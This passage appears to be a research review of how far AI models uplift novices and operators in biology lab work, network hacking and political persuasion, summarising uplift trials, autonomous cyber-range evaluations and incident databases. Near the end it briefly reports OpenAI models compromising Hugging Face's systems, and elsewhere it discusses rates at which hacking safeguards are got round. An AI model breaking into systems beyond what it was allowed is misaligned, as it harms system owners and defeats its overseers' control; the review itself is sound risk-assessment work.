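AI raised the novices' overall accuracy from about 5 per cent to a little over 17 per cent, or to roughly three and a half times its original level. The paper's headline figure, 4.16, is larger because it is a ratio of odds. At 5 per cent accuracy, the odds of a right answer are 5 to 95, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, or a chance of about 18 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, so luck is an unlikely explanation. A bigger concern is that ten people supplied the answers for six of the eight sets.

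The table gives the mean scores that the main text of the paper states, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Question set | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 | 0.411 (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 0.253 | 0.325 | 0.492 |
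| LAB-Bench | – | 0.422 | – | 0.605 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 0.278 | – | 0.107 (average), 0.211 (best) |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | – | – |
| One programming task from ABC-Bench | 0.167 | 0.778 | – | – |

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, though, and could not use AI. The comparison shows that novices with a chatbot can often answer questions that virologists would struggle with under time pressure. It doesn't show whether those novices could do a virologist's job, or how far ahead of them a virologist with the same chatbot would be.

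On most of the question sets, models working alone scored higher than the novices who were using them. On the molecular biology questions, the models scored nearly twice as high. A novice who had copied a good model's answers would have done better than the average participant, so the participants were not getting all the correct answers the models could give. About 83 per cent of participants tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

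Here the limit was the user's skill in operating the AI, but users can get past it by doing less themselves and deferring to the AI. A real offender would have difficulty knowing when to defer. Participants with AI who said they were 100 per cent confident were right only about 45 per cent of the time. Such overconfidence matters far more to someone whose mistake will ruin a month's work or expose them to a pathogen than to someone who can freely try again.

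The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult short questions on which novices with AI scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people contribute more to open-ended work. But the researchers stopped collecting answers early because a few participants had found some of the questions posted in full online. The novices' advantage may therefore have come from searching the web.

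AI gave no benefit on Long-Form Virology. The researchers had given both groups the key paper, and they suspect this changed the task from finding the literature to reading it. If they are right, some of AI's advantage elsewhere came from finding the right source, which helps only people who cannot find it themselves. The result is shaky because the researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions.

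### Eight weeks at the bench

Someone who can answer questions about a laboratory procedure may not be able to carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps with the physical work. Their nonprofit, Active Site, recruited 153 people in the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use both AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

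From late June to late August 2025, the participants worked independently in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to keeping cells alive over many days. Both groups received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but no biology teaching. The people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them.

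The researchers registered their main outcome in advance: completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

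The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The respondents' forecasts were also too high, at 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual completion rates, a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of success only 36 per cent of the time.

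The secondary results suggest that AI helped modestly. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was significant among all the participants. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a significant difference (p = 0.025). People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

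After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did not plan this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome, but it uses far more of the evidence. The result also makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely.

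An offender outside the trial would not face its August deadline, so a head start on the early steps might matter more than it did in the trial. However, participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, set up a workplace, or combine the separate tasks into one continuous project. Success in the trial would therefore not have shown that a novice could complete the whole process alone.

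### What held the novices back

Tacit knowledge is the obvious explanation for the gap between the two biology studies, and some of the participants' reports fit it well. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model, presumably because a video can show things that a written answer can't. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people using AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

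*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) complicates this account by using the transcripts to re-examine one of the central tasks. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group chose the right materials but only 12 of them completed the task, so about four in five seemed to have failed at the physical work.

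The laboratory notebooks show that many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. If only those 29 had a chance of succeeding, the 12 successes give a success rate of 41 per cent. Nobody can know how the others would have done with a correct plan, and they may also have been less skilled. But bad advice from the models explains some of the failures that first looked like a lack of bench skill.

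Zhang and colleagues also found that models of roughly the same generation, tested without a novice user, scored only about 0.49 on molecular biology questions. Model capability was therefore a limit in mid-2025, at least for this kind of planning. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most.

They also found that the older models handled poorly written prompts much less well. Operating a model takes less skill if it can interpret a confused beginner's question, so a better model can ease both limits at once. This makes it hard to tell afterwards which limit was binding.

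Low effort could also explain a weak result. The people with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, and 40 per cent never uploaded an image, though a picture of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. Yet Hong and colleagues found that neither heavier use nor more images predicted success at growing cells. This doesn't rule out low effort, because people may have used AI most when they were struggling. A determined offender could also study in the evenings and ask other people for advice, both of which the trial forbade.

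Safeguards are a poor explanation for the bench result, because the models in that trial ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, though some may have had difficulty and not mentioned it.

The evidence is mixed on whether people who know more biology get more out of a model. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tasks with specialised biological software and wrote increasingly detailed prompts to imitate users with more knowledge. The extra detail helped on some tasks but not on others. Agents often failed because they had trouble running the software or handling the data, which more knowledge of biology would not have solved. However, the prompts were fixed, whereas a real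 expert could respond to such failures as they came up.

### Trials in hacking

Hacking needs no laboratory, and an AI agent can carry out the work as well as describe it. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had access to AI, and the exercises included three complete simulated attacks.

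Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants, though most of the trial's estimates of uplift were not statistically significant. The novices' gains were largest on the first questions of each exercise. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave novices some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it improved their work throughout.

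Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-ups. Safeguards may therefore have lowered the result here, though they did not in the laboratory. The suggestion that novices gain most also conflicts somewhat with the contest data, in which AI seemed to help the strongest teams. Neither finding is firm, and the tools may explain some of the conflict, since RAND's participants used chatbots and the contest teams used agents.

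RAND then tested whether the models in the original trial had been too old. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running models current in April 2026. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck. People in the original trial had spent up to eight hours on the harder exercises and almost never succeeded.

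Within a year, hacking skill had stopped being a serious limit on those exercises. It is less certain what made up for missing skill, because RAND both used newer models and replaced a chatbot that could only advise with an agent that could act. Some of the improvement may come from the agent's harness, which somebody else had already built. The researchers ran the agent themselves, so the test shows how little an operator needed to contribute, but not how many novices would manage to install it. The targets also had no active defenders.

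People still seemed to contribute something in a harder setting. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing (attacking a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). They matched the participants in pairs, mainly by experience, and gave one randomly chosen member of each pair Claude Code running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each person had eight hours with an identical practice network.

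| | People without AI | People with AI | The agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score for severity | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, although someone without AI had the best individual score, 158. The agent alone outscored the average person with AI but never got beyond the outer part of the network. The human was a slight hindrance on the first two measures, as in Zhang and colleagues' biology questions, but human direction looks decisive on the third, which matters most to an intruder. The participants intervened 1,131 times, nearly half the time to tell the agent what to do next.

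The comparison with the agent alone is weak because it rests on a single run. Seven of the 20 people with AI also failed to reach the internal network, so one failure is weak evidence that the agent could not reach it. Yu and colleagues chose their model partly because it seldom refused authorised work, and a stronger model might have needed less direction. Their participants were not novices, so the trial shows that experience and AI together can achieve more than either alone, but not what a beginner would have achieved with the same agent. Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed an undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI agent framework for competition exercises, but one student is too few to measure uplift.

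Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people who had done penetration testing. Of those who used AI, 86.8 per cent said they still had to intervene. Most respondents would keep a human involved even if AI could do everything, mainly to control risk and stay within the permitted limits. Criminals have less reason to care about either, so they may hand over more of the work than professionals do.

None of these trials covered fraud, and their results may not apply to it, because a fraudster's success depends on how the victim reacts as well as on technical work.

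### Slow trials and fast releases

Four new leading models came out while the bench trial was running. According to the METR account, a rigorous trial takes many weeks, but companies usually deploy a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio received access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, and OpenAI released the model 22 days later, which was too soon for an eight-week trial. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) instead describes tests of the model's biological capabilities and its refusals.

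OpenAI's own evaluations of the model follow a similar pattern. In each one that *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes, the model works alone, on tasks such as predicting the results of unpublished experiments and carrying out simulated laboratory work. But developers have not given up on trials with people. Anthropic included two biology uplift trials in its 2026 testing of Claude Mythos Preview.

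Recent releases also make it harder to say whose uplift a trial measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one underlying model in two forms. The generally available form has extra safeguards that prevent it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A trial without those safeguards would measure the danger if someone stole the model or got around its protections, but it would overstate the uplift for an ordinary customer.

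The METR account identifies a shortage of dedicated teams, rather than money, as the main obstacle to running more trials. The bench trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. It cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, one of the question sets in Zhang and colleagues' study. The METR account proposes running a large trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests of models still predict what people can do.

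Rodriguez and colleagues, writing in November 2026, expect that trials with newer models could find greater uplift in laboratory work. Those trials can use the completion rate that Hong and colleagues measured for novices without AI as a baseline.

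## Tests of models without a human operator

A test of a model working by itself takes hours or days, so a developer can run one before every release. Such a test does not show how a novice might misread a good answer or how an expert might correct a bad one, but it still depends on people to write the instruction, decide which programs the model can run and pay for the computing. When a model breaks into a practice network, its success may be partly due to whoever set up the test, and a criminal who wanted the same result would need a substitute for that person's work.

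### What people put around a model

The four main things people can add to a model are a prompt, tools, a harness and computing time. Researchers measure the effect of the prompt, which is the written instruction, by giving the same model the same task in different words. They can also add or remove tools, which are programs the model can operate, such as a web browser. The harness is harder to isolate because a new harness often brings new tools. Researchers usually test it by running one model in two harnesses on the same tasks. Computing time is usually set by a limit on tokens, which researchers can raise while leaving everything else unchanged.

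The same experiment can produce very different results for different models. Suppose two models each try to break into many practice networks, both with an ordinary harness and with a specialised one that took an expert months to build.

| | Ordinary harness | Specialised harness |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 5% succeed | 80% succeed |
| Stronger model | 85% succeed | 95% succeed |

The specialised harness adds 75 percentage points with the weaker model but 10 with the stronger one, so neither the model nor the harness accounts for a fixed share of the result. Testing only the weaker model could therefore exaggerate the importance of assembly skill. If better models replace that skill, the gap between the two columns should shrink from one generation of models to the next.

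### A purpose-built layer in 2025

The first row of the invented table is close to what Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) found in *Incalmo*. They built 40 practice networks of 22 to 50 computers each. An intruder had to take over some machines in order to reach others, as in many real break-ins. Each system had five attempts of up to 75 minutes at every network. The researchers counted a network as a success if the system got hold of at least one important machine or file in any attempt.

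The researchers first gave Anthropic's Sonnet 4 an ordinary command line and a prompt they had written with an expert's help. It succeeded in 3 of the 40 networks. When it worked through a software layer the team had built for the purpose, it succeeded in 37, and in 28 networks it succeeded on all five attempts. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15.

The model was the same throughout, so the difference of 34 networks must come from what surrounded it. The expert's prompt was not nearly enough. Conventional automation was not enough either, since a popular attack-simulation program with no AI also largely failed on the ten networks where the researchers tried it.

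Singer and colleagues then tested ten models on those ten networks. With the layer, each model succeeded in six to nine networks. Small models with the layer succeeded in nine, while larger models without it succeeded in only two. When the researchers removed the central part of the layer, no model succeeded in any network. They concluded that the layer mattered more than the size of the model.

That conclusion holds for the models they tested, but those models differed from one another much less than any of them differs from the models of late 2026. An experiment can't show that a factor is unimportant outside the range the researchers tested.

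The layer contained human-written programs that carried out the individual steps of an attack, and the model mostly chose among those steps. In three of the networks, the researchers replaced these programs with copies of an older model, Sonnet 3.5. When they replaced all of them, the system failed in all three networks. When they replaced only one, the system could still succeed in all three, depending on which program was replaced. So the layer supplied operating skill that the model lacked, as well as organising the model's work.

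### What more computing time buys

In April 2026 a model completed a long simulated attack for the first time. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the target, a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

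Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it neared that limit, and the institute expects that it would have gone further with more tokens. Older models gain much less from extra computing. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a chart of the institute's results in which the curve for OpenAI's GPT-4o flattens early, while the curves for the newest models climb steeply beyond a million tokens. An attacker who spent a large budget on a weak model would therefore have wasted most of the money.

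A footnote in the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* contains a clean measurement of the effect of computing time. The institute's set of shorter, self-contained hacking tasks includes six that would take an expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. When the institute lifted the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. Testers who had kept the limit would have mistaken its effect for a weakness in the model.

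The institute deliberately keeps its limit and uses a simple harness for these tasks. It says that both choices understate what the models can do but let it compare models released at different times. Testers should keep the limit and harness fixed when comparing models, but to find out what a determined attacker could achieve, they should give the model the best harness and the largest budget that such an attacker might have. A single score is unlikely to serve both purposes, and testers often publish figures without stating which one they intended.

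By May the institute had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to be confident that the model had really improved on The Last Ones, where completions rose from three to six, though its success on Cooling Tower also suggests improvement.

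Both simulations were easy in some respects. The models started with access to the network, no defender was watching, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. After the April test, the institute said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

### Zero Energy

The institute spent five months on a harder target, a simulated network called Zero Energy. It built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network follows many of the practices that security experts recommend. Unlike the earlier simulations, Zero Energy has no weak path planted for models to find.

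The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two models, OpenAI's newest, solved Zero Energy without human help in every run they completed, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

| Reported in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | – |
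| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | – |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

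GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would have only about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all twelve. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is a little less reliable because it excludes runs that did not finish.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended.

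The safeguards affect who could repeat the result more than whether the model is capable of it. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that try to get round its hacking safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still gets through. A 15-hour intrusion needs a great many requests to succeed, although a trick that works once may keep working. Many more people could repeat the Zero Energy result if an open-weight model became as capable.

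Of the three conditions, the absence of defenders probably matters most. The security firm Irregular, which tests AI models for developers, compared the same two generations in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 per cent on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85. On evading detection it scored 52 per cent, up from 51. The newer model was therefore better at breaking in but hardly any better at staying hidden, and Zero Energy did not require it to stay hidden. A median run of 15 hours would also give an alert security team a long time to notice the attack.

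Irregular considered GPT-6 Astra a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one whose owners have closed off the known ways in. The institute's models, by contrast, succeeded against Zero Energy in all eleven attempts. The two findings may not conflict, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the institute's models started with access they were not supposed to have.

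Nobody can tell from these runs whether the models would have succeeded from the intended starting point, without the extra access. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the error does not explain why it failed every time and its successors never did.

In these runs, people gave the models a target, a connection to it and a budget, and then left them alone. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can invent and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a high-level goal, or if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. Constantin reports that the institute considers its results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this threshold. A user of such a model would need a goal and some money, but hardly any operating skill.

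### Whether better models replace assembly skill

In Singer's experiment, people had to build software around the model before it could do much. By 2026 this was often unnecessary. Sperisen and colleagues, for instance, solved RAND's exercises with an ordinary commercial coding agent. On Zero Energy, the Astra models went further by forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools, which the institute had not seen a model do in its simulations before.

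Irregular's publications show the same shift. *CyScenarioBench* observes that models often did well on single tasks but failed when they had to put the tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. The later *Introducing SOLVE+* reports that models can now chain single tasks into full operations, which used to be the harness builder's job, and it mentions a group of AI agents that kept up an intrusion for several days.

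These results fit the invented table, in which the specialised harness matters much less once the model is strong, but they don't provide real figures for it. None of these testers ran a 2026 model on Singer's 40 networks both with and without the layer, which would be the direct way to measure how far its contribution has shrunk. The tests also used different targets, time limits and definitions of success. RAND's exercises may have been easier than Singer's networks, although Zero Energy was almost certainly harder.

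RAND's researchers also benefited from the harness that Anthropic had built into Claude Code. It makes little difference to users whether the model no longer needs a good harness or somebody sells one for a few dollars, but the distinction matters more to anyone predicting how much danger the next model will add.

Some assembly skill still seems useful, since the AI Security Institute says that a stronger harness than its own would raise success rates on its shorter tasks. But the minimum skill needed to carry out a working attack on an undefended network has fallen sharply. Guru and colleagues' view that orchestration now separates dangerous hackers from the rest looks weaker for such targets. It could still be right about well-defended networks, where a group might need to coordinate several models and change its approach as the defenders respond.

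Sperisen and colleagues note that some people without technical training may still find it daunting to install Claude Code, but that a chatbot can talk them through it. They also report that in one case an AI model used progress that a different model had already made against the same target, which saved it time and money. If this happens outside the laboratory, a company that only partly repairs the damage from one intrusion may make the next one easier for a less skilled attacker.

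### Persuasion without a technical barrier

Political persuasion by chatbot requires no special equipment or working code, so it can help show whether the surroundings still matter when the task is mostly conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants discussed a political issue for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. They rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their final opinions with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

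| What the researchers varied | How they isolated it | Effect on persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Model size (ten times the computation in initial training) | Gave open-weight models of different sizes the same later training | +1.83 |
| Further training to predict which replies persuade | Ran the same open-weight models with and without it | +2.32 |
| Further training to imitate persuasive conversations | Ran the same open-weight models with and without it | +0.26 (not significant) |
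| A prompt that asks for facts and evidence | Assigned prompts at random and compared it with a basic prompt | +2.29 |
| Personal information about the participant | Compared conversations with and without it | +0.43 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers held later training fixed. Among models that companies had trained further by their own methods, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness (+0.32, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.18 to 1.85). For example, OpenAI released two versions of GPT-4o about seven months apart that were thought to be equal in size, but the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model with a hundred times the computation of the largest in their study would gain only 3.19 points from its size.

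The results for prompts reflect less well on human ingenuity. The researchers based several of their eight prompts on theories of persuasion. Two of the best-known techniques, moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (a long, sympathetic exchange of experiences), did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Asking for facts and evidence worked best, raising the average effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points. An operator who relied on the persuasion literature could easily have made the model less persuasive than one who used the simple instruction.

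Personalisation also had a small effect, never more than one point by any method, although many people have worried about political messages tailored to the individual. Knowing the victim may still matter in other kinds of misuse. A fraudster who impersonates someone's daughter needs to know that the person has a daughter, and these experiments tested nothing similar.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that further training raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg told the University of Oxford (2025) that "very small, widely-available models" can become as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. The result is sound, but the system that picked the most persuasive replies was itself a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations with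 real people. Somebody without a research budget would have to collect such data or obtain someone else's. Skill and resources outside the base model therefore still made a large difference to AI persuasion in 2025, and they were not trivial to acquire.

The most persuasive systems also made less accurate claims. When the later version of GPT-4o had the prompt that asked for facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts. Lower accuracy might not deter a propagandist, but deliberate lying did not seem to explain the persuasiveness. When the researchers told a large model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate and its persuasiveness did not change significantly.

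Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the best model, training and prompt would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across everything they tested. But their participants were paid to take part in a survey, and most people are unlikely to spend nine minutes arguing about policy with a machine outside one. The researchers call this perhaps the most important limit on the practical effect. If they are right, this kind of misuse is limited more by people's attention than by anything a developer or a clever operator can improve.

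### What a hacking score leaves out

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), by the security researchers Lukošiūtė and Swanda, examines the same gap between tests and use outside the laboratory. It argues that a risk assessment has to identify a hazard and estimate how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A hacking benchmark identifies the hazard and helps in estimating its frequency, since offenders are unlikely to use a model that usually fails. It does not measure whether offenders will adopt the model or what harm would follow if they did.

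Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing (fraud by deceptive message) as their main example. Models could write convincing phishing emails by the end of 2022, and researchers published many studies of how well they did it. Yet the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group saw a sudden fall that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably never the bottleneck. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers write implausible messages on purpose, because only the most gullible people answer them. If so, researchers who measured the emails' fluency were measuring a quality that these scammers did not want. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concede that slow adoption could also explain the figures.

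Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 requests of the kind a working hacker might put to a chatbot. Three leading models of the time answered at least 90 per cent of them, and two of the three were right slightly more than half the time. Despite these scores, Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk moderate, because a person needed technical knowledge to use the answers and could already do the same things more slowly without the models.

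In early 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote that AI agents often took "immense skill to build", and that more offenders might adopt them if this changed. It has changed, at least for undefended networks. They also asked for economic figures, which the institute now publishes. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs cost a median of $168, surely much less than 15 hours of a skilled intruder's time. A model that works without help can also attack as many targets at once as its user can pay for. Low cost, ease of use and the ability to multiply attacks are three of the four things that Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected to drive adoption.

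The fourth is getting past defences, on which the 2026 results provide very little evidence. Zero Energy had strong security settings but nobody to respond to an intrusion, and Irregular's scores for evasion barely changed. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders. The simulations also don't show what an attacker would do after getting in, or what the victim would lose.

Some scores may also exaggerate capability itself. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's release, reports that the model scored 100 per cent on a benchmark called ExploitBench but only 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months. The model's training data may have included some of the older flaws, or the newer ones may have been harder. Singer and colleagues raise a similar doubt about popular hacking puzzles, whose solutions are often public. This objection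 applies less to Zero Energy, because it was new when the models first attacked it and no solution had been published.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities offenders will take up, so broad testing is useful as an early warning. They answer that researchers still have to set priorities. Results from 2026 make the objection look stronger. In April only one model could finish an attack on a small, weakly defended network, and by December two could take over a much more secure one. A researcher who had waited for evidence of adoption before building the harder test would not have measured that change.

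Sceptics object more directly that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, describes this objection in its review of Mythos Preview. It is a fair argument against predicting immediate disaster from benchmark scores, but a weaker one for dismissing the scores entirely, since safeguards, vigilant defenders or a lack of interested criminals could each have prevented a catastrophe. Models have also used their hacking abilities outside simulations, as when OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face's systems in 2026.

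## Public incidents and criminal forums

A model that can take over a practice network is dangerous only if somebody uses it to attack real ones. Researchers outside the AI companies rely mainly on news reports and online criminal forums to learn what ordinary offenders do with AI.

### Incidents in the news

The first detailed study of news reports, *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), found very little misuse that required skill. It examined 191 cases reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024. The researchers worked at Google but did not use company records. In nearly nine out of ten cases, people used a model's ordinary features rather than attacking the model itself. The most common tactic was impersonating a real person, usually with a cloned voice or fake video. Another 12 per cent of cases involved falsified evidence, such as pictures of events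 that never happened.

The most common goal was to influence public opinion (27 per cent of cases), followed by making money from products or services (21 per cent) and fraud (18 per cent). Hacking hardly appeared. In one of the larger frauds, scammers faked several of a finance worker's colleagues on a video call and got $25 million.

Marchal and colleagues point out that most of these tactics are older than generative AI, which made them cheaper and more convincing. In one of the few new tactics they found, harassers cloned actors' voices and made the clones read out the actors' home addresses. This took some ingenuity, but the harassers used a voice tool that was already on sale.

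These cases show that people can do a good deal of harm without expertise, but a lack of skill may still be stopping offenders from doing anything harder. News coverage would look much the same either way, because it leaves out people who try to write malicious software with a chatbot and give up after a week.

Later counts mostly confirm the pattern. According to TechRound, the news site Cybernews analyzed the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harmful events involving AI. Of 346 incidents in 2025, 179 involved fake audio, video or images. Fraud accounted for 132, and 107 of those used deepfakes. *Seeking Human Security Consensus* (2026) describes a separate collection of 1,126 incidents, in which by far the largest groups are false information, impersonation and fraud, and damage to people's reputation or dignity.

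*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists 101 additions to the database for August to October 2025, and later editions bring the total to 466 for August 2025 through July 2026. Atherton sorted the additions for February to April and for May to July by type.

| Type of incident | Added February–April 2026 | Added May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation for money | 22 | 27 |
| Political deception and influence | 16 | 25 |
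| Sexual images and sexual abuse | 11 | 12 |
| Hacking and related misuse | 5 | 11 (includes malfunctions of AI agents) |
| All types, including accidents | 109 | 148 |

The first three rows account for 113 of the 257 additions. Much of the rest is not misuse, since the database also covers robotaxi crashes and invented citations in court filings.

Some of the newer entries describe harder work than the cases of 2023. A Japanese teenager allegedly used an AI-written program to break into a company's systems and leak the data of 7.3 million customers. In another entry, the operator of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) relied on a language model. Other entries involve little sophistication. An attacker reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a school stabbing in Finland that injured three pupils. Such an attack needs little capability or ingenuity, so it is hard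 to say how much difference the chatbot made.

### Why the counts do not measure frequency

Atherton warns that the groups in the table do not measure how often each harm occurs. A large share of the political entries for May to July concern Kosovo, because reports around its election led him to search the local press for earlier cases. A researcher who treated the totals as a measure of frequency would conclude that political deepfakes had surged, even though part of the increase came from Atherton's search.

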